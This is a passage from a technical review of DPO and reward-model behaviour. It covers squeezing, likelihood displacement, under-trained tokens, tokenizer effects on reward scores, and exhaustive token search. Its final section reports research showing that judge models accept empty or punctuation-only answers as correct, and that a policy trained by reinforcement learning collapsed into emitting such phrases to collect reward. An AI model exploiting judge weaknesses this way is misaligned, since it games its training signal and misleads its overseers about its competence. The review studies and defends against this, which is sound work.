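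When the template didn't match, MWLR and the version weighted by the final probability did equally well. Christian and colleagues preferred MWLR for its symmetry and used it to compare the values of Llama and Gemma models. The test suits both measures because fifty passes over the data had made the planted words the model's usual answers. It doesn't show whether a measure would detect a change in a token that stays rare, and MWLR gives such changes little weight by design.

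MWLR is therefore useful for inspecting models but would be a poor reward inside the DPO loss. At the start of training, when p = q, the derivative of a token's log-ratio with respect to its logit is 1 − p, while that of MWLR is p(1 − p), which is almost zero for a rare token. A policy trained on MWLR would learn almost nothing from a good answer to which it assigns low probability.

### Where the probability of a rejected token goes

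Lowering the probability of an already improbable token has a large effect on other tokens. At a single position, a gradient step of size s against token y lowers its logit by s(1 − p_y) and raises the logit of every other token j by s·p_j. The increase is largest for tokens that were already likely, so they become more probable relative to the rest. The table shows one large step (s = 1) on an invented distribution over four tokens.

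| Token | Before | After a step against A | After a step against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.438 | 0.680 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.441 | 0.252 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.119 | 0.068 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |

A step against A moves probability from A to the other three. D's probability is already below 0.001, so a step against D can remove no more than that, yet A gains 0.08. Nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C, even though neither was rejected.

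Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier with fixed features, they proved that the rejected label always loses probability and that the most probable of the other labels always gains. The remaining labels tend to lose probability, and lose more when the distribution is peaked or the rejected label was improbable.

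Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in real DPO runs on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 prompts, they tracked the chosen and rejected responses along with rephrasings, answers to other questions and random strings of words. All of these eventually became less probable. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the most likely token at each position of the chosen response and added up the log-probabilities. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, so the models assigned much more probability to the tokens they already ranked highest. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

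*3D-Properties* (2024) instead describes a sharp drop in the rejected response's likelihood and a spread of probability to responses outside the training data. The two accounts are compatible because a model's most likely continuation need not appear in any preference pair.

The weight σ(−m) shrinks as the margin grows, but too slowly for DPO to soon stop by itself. Suppose β = 0.1 and the rejected response's probability falls to a thousandth of its starting value while the chosen one's stays the same. The margin is then 0.69, and the weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.33. For the weight to reach 0.05, the rejected response would have to become about six trillion times less probable relative to the chosen one. Meanwhile, the derivative for a rare token's own logit stays close to one. Consistent with this, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that squeezing grows late in training,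 when the rejected responses have become very improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read both images and text, traces instability to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model has already learned to avoid but that still contribute a large and noisy gradient.

A tokenization fault can produce a rare token by splitting a word in the rejected response oddly. DPO then pushes down that token's probability, even though the text contains no rare word. This is an inference from the gradient, and the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

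### Why the chosen answer can lose probability

Squeezing depends on the chosen and rejected tokens having different contexts. At the first position where two responses differ, both tokens follow the same text. The step for the chosen token lowers every other logit j by s·p_j, and the step against the rejected token raises it by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. Only the two tokens' own logits move, the chosen one up by s and the rejected one down by s. In the example, choosing C and rejecting D would raise C's probability from 0.099 to 0.230, and A and B would keep their ratio of two to one. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and say squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar.

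In a real network the chosen token can lose probability even here, because the logits aren't free parameters. The model computes each one as the inner product of a hidden state h, which summarizes the context, and an output vector W_z for token z. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) analyzed the consequences in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where they use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability during successful preference training.

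For a single pair of one-token responses, a DPO gradient step moves the hidden state h in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. Under their theorem, the chosen token's probability rises less, or falls more, the more closely its output vector aligns with the rejected token's and the more closely the difference between the two aligns with the output vectors of other likely tokens. Those other tokens gain probability in order of their alignment with the difference.

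A made-up example with two-dimensional output vectors shows how DPO can favor the wrong answer. Suppose "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1), so that the first coordinate roughly represents negation. If the annotator prefers "No" to "Never", the difference is (−1, 1). Adding this difference to the hidden state h changes the logit of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 2, as DPO requires, but "Yes" gains 4 on "No" because the step moves h away from the negation that "No" and "Never" share. DPO also updates the output vectors, which raises the logit of "No", so the result depends on which change is larger.

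Razin and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Their prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned three models for one epoch on the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
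|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No", "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", " No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", " Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

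When the chosen and rejected words had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to other spellings of the chosen word. The chosen token's probability fell from 0.99 to 0.03, the second-worst result in the table by this measure, but the tokens that gained probability also mean yes, and some differ from the chosen token only by a space or a capital letter. Logging only the probability of "Yes" would therefore overstate the damage. When the two words had similar meanings, some of the probability went to answers that mean the opposite. The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning, so it was not the cause.

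For longer responses, the theorem adds a term for the hidden states. Razin and colleagues simplified it into a score they call CHES. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the chosen response's tokens, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖².

This score has the same form as the earlier condition on the two responses' gradients, but computing it takes only one pass through the data. When models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the probability of the chosen responses fell further in sets with higher scores and rose in sets with low scores. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall.

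The score also depends on token counts. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99 percent of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so each additional token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. A tokenizer that splits the rejected response into more tokens should also raise the score, though the experiments didn't vary the tokenizer.

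### Rarity and similarity have different remedies

In the most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment*, DPO made models refuse unsafe prompts less often, although the only purpose of the training was to make them refuse. The training responses weren't rare, since Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from the model they were about to train. They preferred refusals to compliance, but for more than 70 percent of the prompts both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model picked the better one. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

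Ren and Sutherland expect pairs sampled from the policy to cause less squeezing, because the policy assigns high probability to its own answers. The fall in refusals therefore suggests that similarity between responses, rather than squeezing, is the cause. Training against a rejected refusal makes the model less likely to refuse in general, much as training against "Never" made "No" less likely.

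Squeezing and likelihood displacement often occur together, and both can lower the chosen response's probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats them as two names for one effect, but the published remedies act on different causes.

Ren and Sutherland make the rejected response less rare by fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO. This seems counterintuitive, and at first it does make the model slightly worse. But after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the model's answers to those of a normally trained model 69 percent of the time, and Claude 3 preferred them 60 percent of the time. After six epochs, the figures fell to 67 and 54 percent. The extra fine-tuning does not make two similar refusals less similar.

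Razin and colleagues instead remove similar pairs. When they kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, the refusal rate no longer fell. Adding an ordinary likelihood term for the chosen response also prevented the fall, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well, but when they kept more, the refusal rate dropped again. Discarding at least 85 percent of a dataset is a large loss, and it may be unnecessary for general instruction following, where Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well. They don't claim that displacement is always harmful.

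### Tokens that models have hardly seen

Some tokens are improbable in every context because they almost never appeared in the model's training data. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, often from different text, so its vocabulary can contain tokens that never appear in the training data. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in the GPT-2 vocabulary that made some models produce nonsense. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) call these under-trained tokens and present a way to find them without access to the training data.

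1. They encode and decode every vocabulary entry, and set aside fragments of characters and tokens that the encoder can never produce from text.
2. They rank the rest by the model's weights. In most models, each token has an input vector, which the model reads, and a separate output vector, which determines its logit. Weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights during training, pulls the input vectors of unseen tokens toward zero, so a short input vector is suspicious. If the model uses the same vectors for input and output, they measure instead how close a token's vector is to the average vector of tokens known to be unused.
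3. They take the top 2 percent of candidates and prompt the model to repeat each one. If its probability never reaches 1 percent, they count the token as confirmed.

The comparison with unused tokens works because every training step pushes down the logits of all tokens except the correct one. Tokens that are never correct receive almost the same update each time, so their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. For OLMo, whose training data are public, these indicators closely tracked how often each token had occurred. Testing only the top 2 percent of tokens confirmed 175 of the 191 that were confirmed by testing all 49,575.

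The numbers depend on the model as well as the tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 993 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 2,540 |
| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 5,117 |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 800 | 5,117 |

Pythia was trained on the same text as its tokenizer and has few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses nearly the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has more than ten times as many. Most of these tokens look like fragments of source code or web pages, such as "$PostalCodesNL" in Llama 3. Mistral's include several runs of punctuation that end in a carriage return, a character found in Windows files, so preference data with code could well contain some of these tokens.

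Land and Bartolo tested whether models can output these tokens but did not study preference training, so the consequences for DPO are inferences. If the reference model gives a token in the chosen response a probability of 10⁻⁹, that token's log-ratio can rise by as much as 20.7. At β = 0.1, this adds 2.07 to the margin, about seven times the margin in the first worked example. The policy can gain much of this reward by learning that one token. Since under-trained tokens have similar output vectors, the theorem on likelihood displacement suggests that moving the hidden state toward one of them would also raise the probabilities of the others.

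A reward model replaces the output vectors for tokens with a single linear layer, but it still uses the input vectors. If a response contains an under-trained token, the score depends on a vector that training has hardly shaped. The Bradley-Terry loss corrects that vector only if the token occurs in the preference data. The score may then shift for reasons unrelated to the answer, in a direction that is hard to predict.

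### Untrained markers in base Llama 3

Chat templates can introduce untrained tokens into every example. Meta released Llama 3 as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as an Instruct model for chat. The Instruct template uses an end-of-turn token and two tokens that enclose the role name. According to *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, a user's corrected version of the base model, the weights for all three tokens are zero in the original 8-billion-parameter model, which might cause NaN ("not a number") gradients. A NaN results from a failed calculation and can corrupt every parameter it updates.

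Daniel Han of the fine-tuning company Unsloth gave the same warning in a 2024 talk, which AI Engineer summarizes. His list of untrained tokens also includes about 250 that Meta had reserved for later use. But NaN gradients have other causes. In *NaN during llama3 finetuning*, a user training the Instruct model applied Unsloth's fix for untrained tokens, but it didn't work.

These reports concern fine-tuning in general, but the zero vectors also limit what preference training can do. A token whose output vector is zero has a logit of zero in every context, so all such tokens are always equally probable. Many people train only LoRA adapters and leave the input and output vectors frozen. The end-of-turn token then can't become more probable than either of the two role markers, so its probability can never exceed one third. If the reserved tokens on Han's list also have zero vectors, the limit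 is about 0.4 percent. Such a model can't learn to end its turns reliably, however many preference pairs it is trained on.

Training all the weights removes this limit, but DPO is still a poor way to introduce the markers. Both responses end with the same token, and the update to its output vector is the difference between the hidden states at the ends of the two responses. If those states are similar, the update is small. The role markers before the answer belong to the prompt, so they have no terms of their own in the loss. Fine-tuning on example answers involves no such subtraction. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's procedure, which includes both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Where the fine-tuning comes first, the model has already seen the markers when DPO begins.

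The published repairs differ in whether they give each marker its own vector, which matters if the vectors are frozen. The corrected version sets all three markers' vectors to the average of the other tokens' vectors. These are no longer zero but are still identical, so the limit of one third remains and the model can distinguish the markers only by context. *Meta Llama 3 8B InitializedEmbeds* instead copies a separate vector for each marker from the Instruct model. Its developer reports that the base model then produces less gibberish when it encounters the markers.

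An engineer can check for this before training by listing the special tokens the template inserts and printing the norms of their input and output vectors. Searching the preference data for the tokens on Land and Bartolo's lists would find ordinary words and code fragments with the same problem. Logging the largest single-token log-ratio in each batch during training would show whether one of these tokens dominates a margin.

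## Scoring the whole vocabulary with ten reward models

A reward model can score any response, even a single token, so a researcher can try every entry in the vocabulary as the answer to a question and sort the entries by score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Researchers now call the method exhaustive token search.

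Two of the results look like tokenization artifacts. More common words tended to score higher, and reward models with different tokenizers ranked words differently. The experiments so far can't rule out other explanations for either result. All the scores come from reward models, so any conclusion about DPO is an inference.

### Every token as an answer

Nine of the ten models were in the top twenty on RewardBench in January 2025, and the tenth was the best 2-billion-parameter model. Six were built on versions of Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2's has about 256,000. Both include word fragments, code, emoji, whitespace and special tokens. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and two variants replaced "greatest" with "best" or "worst".

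The average score ranged from −30.4 for one model to 16.6 for another, so only how each model ranks the tokens is comparable across models. In all ten, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest.

Seven of the ten models gave their highest score to the answer "LOVE". The other three gave theirs to "Love", "LIFE" and "freedom". Some answers just below the top are harder to explain. One model based on Llama 3 8B gave its second-highest score to the special token that ends a text, and its sixth-highest to the code fragment ".Nullable".

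The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model put "sonder" in eighth place. The writer John Koenig coined this word in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. But "sonder" also scored well as an answer for the worst thing ever, as did "depends" and "impossible", so its meaning alone doesn't explain the score.

The lowest-scoring tokens for this Gemma model were mostly slurs, swear words and words for killing or sexual violence, but they also included "pathologist". For a Llama model from the same developer, they were mostly code fragments. The token ".assertFalse" scored lowest, and a plural noun for gay people scored second-lowest. Christian and colleagues suspect that minority groups appear mainly in the rejected responses in preference data, but developers document their training data too poorly to check this.

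### Capitals and leading spaces

Many words have several tokens that differ only in capitalization or a leading space. The table shows scores for the "greatest" prompt from the two models just described. Where a cell has two numbers, one is for the token with a leading space and the other is for the token without it. A dash means the word is not among the model's 22 best answers.

| Word | Gemma 2 2B model | Llama 3.2 3B model |
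|---|---|---|
| "LOVE" | 4.594 and 4.562 | 3.250 |
| "Love" | 4.281 and 4.281 | 2.672 and 2.672 |
| "love" | 4.344 and 4.312 | 2.281 and 2.281 |
| "Wonder" | 4.188 and 4.188 | – |
| "wonder" | 4.094 and 4.094 | – |
| "Freedom" | – | 3.266 and 3.266 |
| "freedom" | – | 3.359 |
| "Opportunity" | – | 2.641 |
| "opportunity" | – | 2.406 |

The leading space made almost no difference. The two lists of best answers contain fifteen pairs that differ only in a leading space, and twelve of them have identical scores. The other three differ by 0.031, which is probably the smallest difference the software could record. All the printed scores fit bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighboring values between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart. Given the numerical variation that Interconnects found in open reward models, a difference this small may not be reproducible.

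This contrasts with the log-probabilities that DPO uses, which can change considerably when a space moves between tokens. But the lists can't show how typical these pairs are. If a leading space had lowered a word's score by several points, only the higher-scoring variant would have appeared in the list.

Capitals mattered more, but they didn't consistently raise or lower scores. In the Llama model, "LOVE" scored 0.97 higher than "love" and ranked fourth, while "love" ranked sixteenth. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means an annotator would prefer "LOVE" to "love" 72 percent of the time. But "Freedom" scored 0.09 lower than "freedom". Capitals can express emphasis, and an annotator would see them, so a difference between "LOVE" and "love" isn't necessarily an artifact.

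### Common words and positive words

To test whether common words score higher, Christian and colleagues regressed score on the logarithm of word frequency, using frequencies from a large collection of British English. They then repeated the regression with each word's sentiment, a rating of how positive or negative the word is, as a second predictor. The table shows how many of the ten models had scores that rose significantly with frequency.

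| Prompt | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "best" | 10 | 2 |
| "greatest" | 8 | 5 |
| "worst" | 7 | 8 |

The control is necessary because positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and a positive word is usually a better answer to a question about the best thing. Suppose a word's score is

score = a + b·f + c·s,

where f is the logarithm of its frequency, s is its sentiment, and sentiment rises on average by d for each unit of f. A regression on frequency alone then finds a slope of b + c·d instead of b. For the "best" prompt c is positive, so leaving out sentiment exaggerates the effect of frequency. For the "worst" prompt c is negative, so it hides part of the effect. With invented values of b = 0.10, d = 0.1 and c = 0.5 or −0.5, the regression on frequency alone gives a slope of 0.15 for "best" and 0.05 for "worst". Controlling for sentiment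 gives 0.10 for both.

The counts in the table changed in the directions this formula predicts. For "best", most of the evidence for a frequency effect disappears, while for "worst" it becomes slightly stronger. The claim that reward models overvalue common words therefore depends mainly on the negative prompt.

The counts are also sensitive to prompt wording. The "best" and "greatest" prompts are nearly the same question, and each model's scores for the two were highly correlated, yet after the control the result is significant for 2 models with one prompt and 5 with the other. Sentiment lists cover only a small part of English, so the controlled regressions may also have used fewer words, which would make significance harder to reach.

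Christian and colleagues compare the effect to "mere exposure", people's tendency to like what they have seen often. They suggest that the reward models inherit this preference from the language models they were built on, which learned to give common tokens a high probability. If so, the reward models inherit only part of the preference. When the researchers ranked the vocabulary by the probabilities of Gemma language models, words such as "The" and "A" came near the top of many lists, but no such words appear among the reward models' highest-scoring answers.

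Even a solid word-frequency effect would not show that token frequency matters. The word frequency of "love" combines all its spellings, while the model has separate tokens for "love", "Love" and "LOVE", each with and without a leading space. The fragment ".setText" isn't an English word, so it has no word frequency, but it may be a common token in the model's training data.

Byte-pair encoders usually number tokens in the order of the merges, so a lower number roughly indicates a more common token. In the Llama model, two of the lowest-scoring entries are ".setText", token 5747, and "(struct", token 6294. The best answer, "freedom", is token 11542, and "LOVE" is token 40835. "love", token 3021, is much more common than "LOVE" but scored lower. These few examples prove little, but they don't suggest that common tokens score higher.

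### Answers of more than one token

Christian and colleagues couldn't score every possible longer answer, so they searched with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps them, using the gradient to find replacements that raise or lower the score. For the Gemma 2 2B model, the best three-token answer it found scored 9.4, about twice the score of the best single token. The worst scored −12.6, compared with −9.6 for the worst single token.

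The high-scoring strings were often ungrammatical and contained emoji or formatting symbols, while many of the low-scoring ones were mostly code. A policy in training could exploit the high-scoring strings, but this search involved no policy. The method doesn't check that its results are canonical, so re-encoding could change the tokens of some strings.

Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with human judgments, using ordinary phrases instead of single tokens. On the website EloEverything, about 12,500 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics. The reward models scored about 7,500 of these topics, whose names average two words. On average, two reward models put about 78 percent of topic pairs in the same order, while a reward model and the human ranking agreed on about 65 percent (Kendall correlations of 0.55 and 0.29). People ranked "Universe"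 first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. People ranked "Black people" around 200th, and the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The website's users aren't a representative sample, but the result shows that the low scores for minority groups aren't limited to one-token answers.

Scores for single tokens may be a poor guide to scores for full answers. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) used the one-token method on ten reward models to compare tokens found only in standard American English texts, such as "Calculate", with tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna". The dialect tokens scored 0.55 points higher on average. Elle then gave the same models complete reasoning problems in standard English and in African American English, each with the same correct answer. Scores were 0.43 points higher for standard English on algorithm problems, but 0.14 points higher for the dialect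 on planning problems.

The two tests differ in length and in where the dialect appears, which is the answer in the first test and the question in the second. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain score differences between questions. The first result may also arise simply because a word from a math problem is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

### Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models

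Each of the ten reward models uses one of two tokenizer families, so tokenization could explain a difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based models. In the 2025 data, the choice of base model accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens, but it explained little more once the regression included their RewardBench ranks. However, three of the four Gemma models were in the top five on RewardBench and all the Llama models were between tenth and twentieth, so ten models are too few to separate the effect of base model from that of RewardBench rank.

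In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues tested the same ten reward models with 54 prompts and lists of words that psychologists use to measure values. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. When asked about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did, with medium-sized differences (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, the ten best answers included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

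For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, and communion words ranked higher in the Llama-based models. This is evidence against the simplest tokenization artifact, in which a tokenizer makes the token for "freedom" score higher whatever the question, because "freedom" would then rise in both cases.

The study also used a list of moral words, for which the reversal was incomplete. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both kinds of question, and Llama-based models did the same with words about authority. These differences could come from the tokens themselves rather than from values.

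### The difference in the base models

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models behind the reward models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. For positive questions, Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. The pattern reversed for negative questions. The result held for both the pre-trained and instruction-tuned models, so the difference existed before any preference training.

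A comparison of 21 pairs of larger and smaller models from the two families used the mixture-weighted log-ratio described in the previous section. In every pair, "Freedom" was more characteristic of the Llama model than "Love" was. The gap generally grew with model size.

One-token comparisons can miscount words that a tokenizer splits. In the comparison of the two small models, the tokens most characteristic of Llama include "Freedom", "Un", "Har" and "Friend". If the model was about to write "Unity", "Harmony" or "Friendship", the last three are the beginnings of communion words, but a list of complete words would miss them. Their scores add up to 0.26, compared with 0.50 for "Freedom", so counting them as communion would probably reduce the difference without reversing it. The method also can't compare answers that are single tokens in only one vocabulary. "Sonder", for example, is a single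 token for Gemma but not for Llama, so it is excluded.

DPO should preserve such differences between base models, because its ideal policy only reweights the reference model's probabilities. Suppose one reference model makes "Freedom" four times as likely as "Love" and another makes it a quarter as likely. If both learn the same reward, their "Freedom"-to-"Love" ratios will differ by a factor of 16 after training, as they did before. This follows from the DPO formula, but the study didn't train models with DPO to test it.

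### Training on the same preference data

Published reward models differ in their training data and settings, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data, hyperparameters and Bradley-Terry loss. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored its whole vocabulary. The table also includes an experiment with Qwen2.5 3B and two existing reward models from other researchers.

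| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Difference at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000, from Skywork | narrowed early, then remained |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | largely overcome |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | remained |
| Llama and Gemma, existing models with a different loss | more than 630,000 | remained |

With the Skywork data, the difference was largest at the first checkpoint and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Christian and colleagues estimate that overcoming it takes roughly 100,000 pairs. Each model went through its dataset twice, so more data also meant longer training, from about 1,600 steps for the smallest dataset to about 13,000 for the largest. But the difference stopped shrinking early in the Skywork run, which suggests that extra steps alone wouldn't have been enough to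 overcome it. The results include only one model for each combination of base model and dataset, so we can't tell from them how much the difference varies from run to run.

The last row doesn't contradict the estimate of 100,000 pairs. The training method for those reward models is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and may also preserve its biases.

The Qwen-based reward model favored communion words even more than the Gemma-based one, so it differed more from the Llama-based model than the Gemma-based one did. Yet Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 split most English words in the same way, because both extend the same OpenAI vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while Gemma's vocabulary is quite different. This suggests that the tokenizer isn't the main cause of the agency and communion difference, though it could still contribute.

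After the Qwen model was trained on the Skywork data, its highest-scoring answer to the "greatest" question was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of "MERCHANTABILITY", which appears in capitals in many software licenses. In normal text the fragment follows an "M". Preference data is unlikely to contain it as a complete answer, so training would not have taught the model what score to give it. Exhaustive token search is good at finding such tokens, but their scores are weak evidence of how the model scores real responses.

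### Separating the tokenizer from the base model

The controlled experiments used the same preference data and training settings, but the base models differed in pre-training data, architecture, size and instruction tuning as well as in tokenizer. The shared length limit of 1,024 tokens can also cover different amounts of text, depending on the tokenizer.

A researcher could quickly test any existing reward model by scoring "Freedom" as one token and again as "Free" and "dom". The text and the model's weights would be identical, so only the tokenization could explain a difference in score. Elle did something similar with nine language models by splitting text into single characters. The accuracy gap between standard English and the dialect widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the usual token boundaries didn't explain the gap. But this kind of test gives a model token sequences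 that were rare in its training, and it can't show what the model would have learned with another tokenizer.

To find that out, researchers would need base models that differ only in their tokenizers. *TokSuite* (2025) provides 14 language models with the same initialization, architecture and training data but different tokenizers. Nobody appears to have turned them into reward models for this purpose.

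1. Train a reward model from each of the 14 on the same preference texts, with several random seeds per tokenizer. Shorten long responses at the same character rather than at the same token.
2. Give every reward model the same list of complete answers, from single words to full paragraphs, and let each tokenizer encode them in its normal way.
3. Compare how much the rankings differ between tokenizers with how much they differ between seeds. If the two are about equal, the tokenizer has no detectable effect on the rankings.

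Scoring complete answers matters because each vocabulary contains different tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) makes the general point that comparisons across vocabularies need a measure that doesn't favor one tokenizer. It also notes that a trained model can be moved to a new tokenizer, so researchers could run another test by giving a Gemma model Llama's tokenizer before training it as a reward model. The move may require extra training, so a control model should receive the same amount with its original tokenizer.

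Comparing the 14 models could also settle the question about frequency. The models share their training text, so a word is equally common for all of them, but the frequency of its tokens depends on the tokenizer. If a word's score changed with the frequency of its tokens from model to model, the word's meaning and sentiment could not explain the change.

However, changing a tokenizer alters thousands of vocabulary entries at once. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites work by Lesci and colleagues that estimates the causal effect of a single entry. For reward models, one could compare words that only just made it into a vocabulary with equally common words that just missed it. The two groups would differ little except that each word in the first would be a single token, while each word in the second would be split into several.

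## Near-empty responses that reward models accept

Some reward models approve responses that contain no answer, such as a single punctuation mark or a phrase that only announces a solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found this fault when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025).

The reward in that run came from a judge, a language model that receives a question, a reference answer and a response. It outputs "YES" for a reward of 1 if the response matches the reference, and "NO" for a reward of 0 if it doesn't. A judge generates its verdict as text, while the reward models in earlier sections compute a score from a hidden state.

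### A collapsed training run

Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the model moved far from its starting point. When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 other questions, 94 percent of its outputs were the same short opening phrase with nothing after it. Nearly all the rest were similar phrases. The judge accepted about 90 percent of these outputs as correct.

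To find out how common the fault was, the researchers submitted ten strings as answers to every question in five sets of reasoning problems. The strings were a blank space, three punctuation marks and six stock opening phrases in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them answers a question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives the false positive rates in percent. The first two columns are for one punctuation mark and one opening phrase on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and the last two cover all strings and datasets.

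| Judge | Punctuation mark | Opening phrase | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 91.7 | 88.7 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.5 | 89.3 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.6 | 87.8 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.6 | 24.2 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| o1 | 6.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.6 | 23.8 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| Omni-Judge | 43.4 | 38.6 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
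| General-Verifier | 8.3 | 55.2 | 9.7 | 87.0 |

The last two are models that other researchers trained specifically to check answers.

The larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the problem itself and then compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the response. They tested this by leaving the question out of the judge's prompt. The 72-billion-parameter model's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH. On a set of open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, so the explanation is incomplete.

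Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably fix the problem. For the smaller Qwen model, it raised the rate on GSM8K from 12.8 to 87.6 percent. Reasoning step by step may encourage the judge to solve the problem itself, which would explain the increase.

### Retraining on truncated responses

To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 judgments. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 of the questions again, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labeled it "NO". These sentences usually restate the task without solving it. None of the ten test strings appeared among the new examples. The table compares three judges based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

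| Training | Average false positives (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| 160,000 judgments | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The same judgments and 20,000 truncated responses | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Most of the improvement came with the ordinary judgments, although part of it may be due to the different prompt that both trained judges use. The truncated responses removed most of the remaining errors and barely changed agreement with human verdicts (Cohen's kappa was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without). A 32-billion-parameter version was slightly less robust, with an average of 0.8 percent and a worst case of 5.4 percent. The researchers report no new training run against a repaired judge, so it is unknown whether a policy would find other strings that work.

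A developer can also choose a different kind of judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that generative verifiers, which write out text before giving a verdict, were highly vulnerable to such strings whether or not they had been fine-tuned for the task. Discriminative verifiers, which output only a decision, resisted them, including when they supplied the reward in reinforcement learning.

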